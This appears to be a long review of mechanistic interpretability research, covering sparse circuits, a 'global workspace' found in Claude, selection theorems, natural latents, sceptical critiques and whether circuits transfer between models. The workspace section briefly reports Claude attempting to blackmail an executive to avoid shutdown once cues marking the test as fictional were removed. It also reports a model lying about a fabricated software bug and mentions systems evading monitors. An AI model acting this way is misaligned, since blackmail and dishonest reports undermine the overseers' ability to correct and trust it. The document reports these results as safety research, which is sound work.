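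Another circuit gives a small example of how understanding a mechanism can help predict a failure. When a list contains another list, Python code has to close both with two brackets. One attention head in the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, which gives an estimate of how deeply the lists are nested, and a later head applies a threshold to that estimate. The researchers saw that this average must shrink as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would close nested lists wrongly once they were long enough, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits the team had not traced.

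That result is evidence that a finding from a sparse model can be informative about an ordinary dense one. The evidence is limited because the dense models were also small and could have shared the weakness for some other reason. Someone who tried long lists would also have found the failure, though they would not have known to expect it.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations, called "bridges", between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across,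 the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and both tests used a dense model with four layers.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. So the field's most complete findings are about models nobody would deploy, and the value of those findings for later systems depends on whether ordinary models contain similar circuits.

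### How findings feed methods

Gao expects researchers who understand small models rigorously to find recurring motifs in them and build those motifs into more efficient algorithms for larger models, so weight-sparse training itself does not need to scale. An interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He thinks an expensive technique is worth using at the start because it imposes few preconceptions about what researchers will find.

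A motif is an abstract pattern that turns up in many different circuits. The term comes from biology, where understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it. Olah and colleagues described one they called "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways that suppress each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The team thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but that researchers would first need a stock of well-understood circuits to study them.

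Gao and colleagues propose a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If transformers of all sizes share motifs, researchers could learn from these models what to look for in frontier models. They also suspect that a lack of good units for describing computations limits automated interpretability, and that sparse circuits could provide those units. If so, some of the findings researchers now make by hand would improve future automated methods.

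One finding has already clearly led to new methods. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that do not mix them. Researchers have since tried the first with sparse autoencoders and the second with weight-sparse transformers. They would have had little reason to build either without the idea of superposition, though the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders on some practical tasks show that a good finding does not guarantee a good method.

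### A global workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's commercial Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5. They concluded that a small part of Claude's activations works much like what some neuroscientists call a global workspace. In global workspace theory, which is influential but disputed, many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that the other processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

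They found this part of the activations with a new method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later on:

1. For a thousand ordinary text prompts, calculate how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at every later one.
2. Average the results into a single matrix, J, for that layer. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context.
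3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J and treat the result as if it were the final stream:

scores = U × normalize(J × h)

U is the matrix the model uses to turn the final stream into a score for each token. The lens outputs a ranked list of words, and it also gives a direction for each word, which researchers can add or remove. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space.

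Directions chosen for their effect on the model's words predictably affect those words, so the more interesting tests involve words the model never produces. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

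The researchers then checked whether the effect depended on the J-space or whether any representation of the concept would have worked. They built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each one into the part inside the J-space, which held 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

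A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Exchanging France for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the procedure worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Much of what Claude does bypasses the workspace. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When they suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, Claude could still classify sentiment and pick answers out of a text, but its accuracy on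 questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero.

This finding is more likely to last than a circuit made of specific attention heads, because it describes a kind of organization that models could implement in many ways. If it recurred in later models, researchers would know to look in the middle layers for a model's unspoken reasoning and could read some of it with little effort. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words that marked the scenario as artificial.

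The finding also suggested a new way to train models. If silent reasoning uses representations of what a model might say, then changing what the model would say when interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections when interrupted in the middle of a task. They then tested, without interrupting it, whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after. Removing the directions that the training had strengthened raised the score to 0.22.

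So far, the evidence that the workspace recurs comes from a few closely related models made by one company. The team also found it in a Claude model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so that stage of training does not create it. But they do not know when it develops or how it depends on size and architecture. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. This shows that the method can run on another model, but not that other models rely on the same structure. The lens produces a list of words for any transformer, whether or not those words play any part in its reasoning, so a claim that the workspace recurs has to rest on the exchange and suppression experiments.

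Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global neuronal workspace model, the version of the theory that inspired much of this study, have also examined the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they report that Anthropic's team revised its study partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication.

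Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems may converge on a workspace under the right pressures, since brains and language models differ so much in other ways. They also suggest that Claude's workspace is made of words because a language model can act only by producing tokens, which makes it convenient for its parts to share information in a form close to tokens. If so, models that generate images might also develop a visual workspace, and a model that did most of its thinking in vectors might have a workspace that is hard to read with this lens, even if the broader finding still held.

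### Whether full understanding is attainable

A commenter on Gao's post objected that its goal is probably impossible. If the goal is for a person to answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system, the person would have to hold in mind all the detail the system has absorbed from the world. Unlimited time for each question would not help much, because to be sure of an answer they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the system that could invalidate it.

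The commenter then considered the weaker goal of settling for good but imperfect arguments that are still much more robust than those pragmatic methods provide. They were once more hopeful about this, but now think that backup components, and components that push against the right answer, make it hard in practice. They also did not see why research with such a modest goal should be called ambitious.

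Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. The case for findings can still hold, because a finding doesn't have to be part of a complete account to be true of later models or useful to someone studying them. For example, the commenter's doubts involve two troublesome kinds of component, both of which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A researcher who knows about them will be slower to conclude that a head is unimportant just because removing it changed nothing.

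Another commenter argued that a deeper understanding of models is still worth pursuing because it might let developers correct the cause of a fault directly, and might also be harder to evade. If developers instead select models that look good on an interpretability tool, they favour models whose faults the tool does not detect. The commenter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour, even if its present results seem very limited.

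The first commenter's dispute with Gao was narrow. They liked most of the ambitious research programmes and wanted them in the field's portfolio, because the programmes seemed especially likely to give researchers new capabilities. They also thought many of them were more "future-proof" than the alternatives, meaning more likely to generalize to very different AI systems. But they disliked justifying the work by how good it would be to reach a goal that is probably out of reach. They thought it quite plausible that they and Gao would agree on what to do.

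## Two views that reject the choice: general theory, and doubt that either will last

People who favour methods and people who favour findings both expect something learned from today's models to stay useful, but some researchers doubt this. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of agency, thinks that today's tools and circuit descriptions will not last, and that the field needs theorems about which internal structures capable systems will have. Other critics think that mechanistic interpretability may fail in any form.

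### What interpretability would have to survive

Wentworth's complaint in *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022) is partly economic. He observes that societies pay for science because its results accumulate. Physicists work out a law once, and other people reuse it in millions of settings. In interpretability, some tools and principles carry over, but most of what researchers learn about one network loses its value when a new one replaces it.

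In 2022 he also listed three things interpretability would need to survive Soares's sharp left turn. It would have to keep working, without large new investment, when architectures and training change and when a running system changes its own concepts. It would have to tie internal structures robustly to something people understand, which could be a mathematical object such as a search process or a thing in the world. And it would have to guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses the structures researchers can recognize.

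No existing technique comes close to providing that guarantee. Even the circuit found in GPT-2 small was incomplete. Wentworth thinks most of a technique's value for safety comes from ruling out that researchers have missed something, because developers who use a partial tool to select models will favour models whose faults it cannot detect. He adds that understanding a hundred parts separately does not amount to understanding the system they form. If it did, neural networks would already be easy to understand, because a single neuron is very simple.

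### Selection theorems

Wentworth uses selection theorems, which he introduced in *Selection Theorems* (2021), to seek findings that survive a change of architecture. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit.

His standard example is the coherence theorems of decision theory. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap they like. A trader can keep offering these swaps and collect pennies indefinitely. The theorems generalize this by showing that any strategy that no alternative beats outright is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. If selection weeds out strategies that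 lose for certain, the survivors should behave like maximizers, whatever they are made of.

Wentworth would apply theorems of this kind to interpretability in three steps:

1. Find a useful structure in one network, such as a circuit that acts as a filter.
2. Work backwards through the theorem to the feature of the training data or environment that selected for the circuit.
3. Work forwards to the structure that the same feature should produce in another network, and look for it there.

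A finding would then come with a statement of where it holds. Wentworth thinks a structure that does not recur was probably an accident of one network and would have been of little use later. He considered searching two networks directly for matching structures as a shortcut, but thought the search would be computationally hopeless and that nobody would know when a new architecture had broken the comparison. A reader proposed showing both networks the same images and pairing the units that respond most alike. Wentworth answered that networks do not always store information in single units, but also in directions and in changes to whole matrices.

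Wentworth admits that the main part of the plan is missing: "We need the actual theorems." The coherence theorems are not enough, because neither their assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents. According to a reader's review of *Selection Theorems*, they assume that an agent's preferences never change, do not depend on how it reached its situation, and rank every pair of options. People and financial markets violate these assumptions, yet the markets are still hard to exploit. The reviewer also doubts that "agent" is the right category, because a language model trained only to predict text does not obviously have goals. Coherence theorems pose a further problem for interpretability because they are about behaviour, and two systems can behave identically while computing in different ways.

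### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest result so far to the theorem Wentworth wanted. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, meaning an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of every possible next state. The proof does not depend on the agent's architecture or training.

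It works by questioning the agent's policy, the rule that turns its history and its goal into an action. The questioner sets goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot will tend to choose the option more likely to succeed, so its choice carries information about the odds. From enough of these choices, an algorithm can estimate the transition probabilities, with an error no larger than

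√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error for an event of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.11. For an event of probability 0.01 it is at most about 0.022, more than twice the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about rare events. The team also proved that an agent with only immediate goals need not learn a world model at all.

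They tried a simplified version of the algorithm on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agent learned to pursue longer sequences of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomized agent is less accurate.

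This result carries over to new architectures better than any circuit description does. It also supplies an algorithm that works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so it needs no retraining, unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder. But the algorithm uses only the agent's behaviour, not its activations. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A researcher who wants to monitor a model's plans would learn that the model contains the knowledge, but not where. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

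The original theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, which matter a lot to safety researchers.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's second requirement, a robust tie between internal structures and things people understand, depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries of the world. It resembles the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues, but it covers any kind of mind and attributes the shared summaries to the world, which lends itself to some summaries more than others.

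Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of this idea a precise form. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. They call a latent Λ natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ can be computed from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other, so temperature mediates between the regions.

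Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half holds because any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, and a redundant latent consists entirely of shared information. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and, likewise, from X₂ alone.

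The theorem allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

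However, a natural latent does not always exist, and the theorem is about ideal reasoners with explicit probability models. Nobody has proved that a trained transformer's activations contain latents that mediate in the required sense. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive reason to expect natural latents in real systems, which is that limited internal bandwidth favors passing along the smallest variable that suffices. Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing Alice's from it could be extremely complicated, and interpretability researchers need something they can read with a probe or a lens.

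The theorem also does not guarantee that all important thinking uses the recognizable structures. It shows that Bob's latent includes everything in Alice's, but his may include much more. Wentworth has argued that a system gains no capability by using other abstractions, because the natural ones already summarize everything relevant at a distance. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem.

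Before the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition, under which the observations need not fix the latent exactly. One reader's example is a bathroom in which the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether someone has goosebumps. Temperature explains the connection between the two signs, but neither reveals the exact temperature. If both signs change at about the same temperature, either one shows a coarser variable, which is whether the room is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, an exactly readable one exists too, at least approximately. The stricter definition in the 2025 paper would then lose no generality. Wentworth and Lorell later found a step they could not repair, and a note on *Natural Latents*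 withdraws the claim. They announced a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem holds without this result, but the result affects how widely the theorem applies.

For trained networks, the proofs cover only very simple cases. Ziyin and Chuang explain a 2025 proof about deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only a linear function of their input. Under standard training, two of these networks with different widths, depths and data learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. This is remarkable because most equally good solutions do not have this property. But language models are not linear, and the proof suggests at least six ways the convergence can fail.

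Experiments could make up for some of the missing theory. A 2023 critique, quoted in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, said that nobody had run a major empirical test of natural abstractions in the more than three years since work on them began. It also suggested that ordinary interpretability research was making more progress on universality. If so, the theorists depend on the kind of model-specific findings they hoped to replace.

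### If the structure does not hold still

Some critics think mechanistic safety work depends on two unproven assumptions: that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for present techniques to remain relevant, and that researchers can reliably infer from that structure how safe a system is.

These critics use "substrate" for whatever turns an abstract task into a working system, including the algorithm, the architecture and the hardware. In Marr's terms, it covers everything below the level of the problem itself. A program can run on an ordinary computer or inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but understanding how it works in the grid does little to help someone debug it on the computer. Similarly, someone who knows how ordinary computers factor large numbers knows very little about designing a quantum algorithm for it. Translating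 between substrates is possible but takes skilled work, sometimes by a whole subfield.

In the mildest scenario, the model itself stays the same, but developers surround it with scaffolding, meaning software that gives it tools, external memory and the ability to act over many steps. Findings about the model stay true, and methods still return true results. But the findings and methods cover less of what matters, because a probe that detects planning in the model's activations could miss a plan that the system keeps in a text file.

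A new architecture makes more interpretability work obsolete. When transformers displaced recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, claims about particular recurrent components no longer applied to the leading models. If something displaced transformers, findings about their components would also stop applying, while findings about algorithms might hold. Adapting methods would take work but is possible, and researchers have already adapted transformer tools to a newer architecture called Mamba.

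AI systems might also design the next architecture without regard for whether people can understand it. Critics cite a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though nothing connected them to the path from input to output. The circuit relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip. Existing knowledge of circuit design and any method that traced the wiring would have been misleading. Switching parts off one at a time would still have shown which ones mattered, though not why. Methods that assume little about how a system works have the best chance of working on an AI-designed architecture, but may yield only a list of important parts. Researchers may also be stuck with outdated models while AI systems move on to newer designs.

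A system that modifies itself could make a finding obsolete between inspections. Language models already do something somewhat similar when they learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. A method would remain useful only if it ran quickly and automatically, so one that needs months of expert effort would be no more useful than an old finding.

The broadest scenario involves many interacting systems. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described futures in which competition leads companies to hand over more and more work to AI, starting with programming in one version and management in another. Each model could be safe by itself. Findings and methods would then remain accurate but miss the danger, which arises from interactions between models. Capable systems might also deliberately evade whatever monitors researchers build, and then old findings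 and rerun methods could both give false reassurance.

These scenarios show that structural stability is an assumption, but they don't establish how likely that assumption is to fail. Layered networks trained by gradient descent have dominated the field for over a decade, and transformers for much of that time. In several scenarios, findings also fail sooner than methods, which supports investing in methods more than giving up on both.

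### Results that did not stand the test of time

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, thinks the field has already failed on its record. He argued in the magazine AI Frontiers, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), that celebrated results have repeatedly caused excitement and then fallen apart. He gives five cases:

- Feature visualization, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but many respond to several unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret.
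- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers reported that the maps barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In BERT, an early language model, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron. With a different dataset, the pattern vanished.
- DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
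- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, as Nanda's team had reported.

Hendrycks argues that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave most of them out. Such an explanation will tend to miss rare cases, which are often where the risks are. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, he says, nobody would need such a large model. He prefers to work top-down with representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. He recommends putting fewer resources into mechanistic work.

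His cases are damaging, but they are not examples of reorganization. The BERT pattern failed on new data and the Chinchilla circuit failed on a new format, both in the same model where they were found. Saliency maps and feature visualizations misled people about the networks they were looking at. In each case, the original claim was too strong or the method did not show what it seemed to show, even for the model being studied. This is a warning to people who would rerun methods as much as to people who collect findings, because a faulty method will produce faulty results on every new model. His list also leaves out successes such as the curve detectors.

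The compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model in terms a person can grasp. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour, since an explanation of why a model fails on long nested lists does not have to cover everything else the model does. Hendrycks also remains in the debate about what to invest in, because representation engineering is a method that people can run on new models, and it depends on those models still representing concepts as patterns that researchers can find and edit.

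### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answered the sceptics claim by claim that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He does not name Hendrycks but addresses many of the same arguments. He replies to those who think networks are too complex to explain that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to explain. This is only partly right, because people did not design the mechanisms that training produces. But researchers do have an advantage over biologists, because they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly.

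Potts's better evidence is a list of cases in which analysis led to improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining image classifiers to find one that set a record on ImageNet, a standard test. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, led to better state-space models, a family of networks that carry information forward in a running summary. This second case bears directly on reorganization, because a finding about transformers helped people build a different kind of model. The finding described a useful computation, so no particular head had to carry over. Potts also argues that interpretability need not lose out to scale. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found better schemes for doing so, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

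He concedes a point on safety, where he thinks progress has come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuits played no part. He writes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here". Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the next month, came closer to one, because researchers intervened on the model's activations to check how much recognizing a test affected its behaviour.

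Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial.

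## Do findings carry over to other models?

The case for investing in findings depends on whether what is true of one model is also true of others. Researchers have tested this directly, with results that seem to conflict. In one study, a direction found in a model with 1 billion parameters was as effective at steering a model 70 times larger as that model's own direction. In another, a circuit found for one version of a task worked poorly on a slightly different version in the same model. The two studies compared different things, so it helps to first define what it means for two models to share a mechanism.

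### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds two attention heads in Pythia-14m, a very small open model, that track which adjectives belong to which noun, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what this would tell us about other models. Head numbers, including 9.9 in GPT-2 small, don't identify corresponding heads in other models, or even in the same model retrained from a different random seed. If the result generalizes, the models must be similar in some other way. Neuroscientists have the same problem because no two brains are identical. They match cells across brains by features such as gene expression, connections, development and firing rate.

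Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two language models could correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job, so disabling either one changes behaviour in the same way.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they sit in similar layers, counted either from the bottom or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways. The noun heads might always draw on heads that attend to the previous word, for example.
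- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of possible weights.

He considers the functional axis the most important. Induction heads do well on the first four axes because they do the same job in many models, emerge at similar times and relative depths, and are partly defined by how their parts connect. He knows of no test on the fifth.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott tested the scheme on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and are among the simplest mechanisms a transformer can have. The Pythia models suit this work because their developers released several sizes and seeds, with copies saved throughout training. Trott measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.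 Seeds of the same size developed 1-back attention at nearly the same time. The pattern of development also matched closely across sizes, although larger models developed 1-back attention earlier, faster and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent.

Trott recorded where the heads attend but did not disable them, so his evidence is more about how the heads develop than what they do. Simple mechanisms like this one are also the most likely to recur in other models.

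### Circuits during training and across sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied more complicated mechanisms in the same family of models. They chose four easy tasks, including indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The other three were choosing a pronoun to match a name, completing a range of dates with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They looked for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they estimated each connection's importance from gradients, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

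The same kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name movers, for instance, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, about when the models became able to do the task. Individual heads then changed function. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role just as a head six layers later gained it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

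To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the name-completion circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m and divided it into three steps. For each step, they calculated how much of the work the expected heads were doing:

share = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling everything that could feed the same step

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady as individual heads gained and lost their roles, and were also high in the larger models. So although head 4.6 was a name mover for less than a tenth of training, the description of the algorithm held from the time the circuit formed.

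The details still varied between models. The circuit in Pythia-160m had no duplicate token heads, which the larger models used. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, lowered the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name and so helped with the task. A researcher who found these heads in Pythia and assumed they had the same effect as in GPT-2 small would get the direction of that effect wrong.

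All the Pythia models have the same basic architecture and learned from the same data, and the tasks are simple enough for a model with 160 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues think results may well differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways. Their stability measure also tests how well each checkpoint fits an algorithm they identified at the end of training. When that algorithm accounts for 50% of the effect, components outside the description account for the other half, and those could change without affecting the score much.

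### Circuits for different versions of one task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the prompts. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the grammar, vocabulary or difficulty but not what the model had to do. For indirect object identification, one version named three people instead of two, and another used the passive. They looked for a separate circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

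The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. When each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, the average overlap between versions of one task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, which means that circuits of equal size share between 46% and 80% of their connections. Two random circuits of that size would overlap by only about 0.03, so the similarity isn't due to chance. But the circuits for two different tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, overlapped by 0.26, which is close to the lowest average for versions of one task.

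The circuits also worked less well on other versions of their own task. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sentences with two people reproduced 73% of the model's behaviour on those sentences, but only 42% on sentences with three. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the second object in a list scored 111% on that position and 33% on the eighth. Scores can exceed 100% because a circuit can outperform the full model when it leaves out components that hurt performance. The circuits for addition were an exception, as none lost more than 7 points.

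A further experiment suggests that a circuit may not be a single mechanism. A circuit found from box questions alone reproduced 5.8% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic. When the team replaced a tenth of the box questions with arithmetic, the search found a single circuit that reproduced 87.1% of it. The search had combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the high score. Researchers who report "the circuit" for the same task in two models may therefore be comparing different mixtures of mechanisms if they used different prompts.

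Circuits can have very different connections and still serve much the same function, so the low overlaps do not show that a model has a new algorithm for every phrasing. In a revised version of the paper, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that in all but 7, at least one variant's circuit worked on the other's examples. They also cite work showing that several circuits with little overlap can each support the same task.

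### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

If circuits correspond between models, a researcher could study a small model and work out where to look in a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a system to do this:

1. Score every attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task.
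2. Multiply the scores by a matrix W to predict the importance of every component in the large model.
3. Run the large model with each component's activation blended between a clean and a corrupted run, keeping more of the clean activation where the predicted importance is higher.
4. Adjust W so that the output stays close to the clean output while the circuit stays small.

The team trained W on some tasks and tested it on another. They scored each predicted circuit by its average faithfulness over all possible sizes. A random W scored 0.25 in most settings.

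Circuits predicted for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the 1-billion-parameter version averaged 0.44 on tasks that W had not been trained on. Searching the larger model directly gave 0.38. But the direct search was a weak baseline, because on three of the six tasks it scored between 0.25 and 0.28, about the same as a random map.

The prediction compared less well with direct search when direct search worked. On a multiple-choice task in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, direct search scored 1.02, and the best circuit predicted from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.51. Between two small Qwen models, direct search scored 1.07 and the prediction scored 0.30. Shao and colleagues report that the predictions recovered 50% and 28% of the direct result. Subtracting the 0.25 that a random map achieves from each score lowers these figures to about 34% and 6%.

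Shuffling the small model's importance scores generally made the predictions worse, so the small model did contribute something. When the team replaced the learned map by matching each layer to the layers at the same relative depth in the larger model, the predictions were no better than random.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The best transfer results are for directions in a model's activations. Armstrong and colleagues tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's, and used the map to transfer tools they had built on the source.

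One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between the source model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. A second used the model's activations to score how correct each answer to a multiple-choice question looked, and a third classified film reviews as positive or negative. The team built the transferred tools using labels for the source model's prompts but none for the target's.

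They measured success on the first two tools by the recovery ratio:

recovery = (effect of the carried tool − baseline) / (effect of the target's own tool − baseline)

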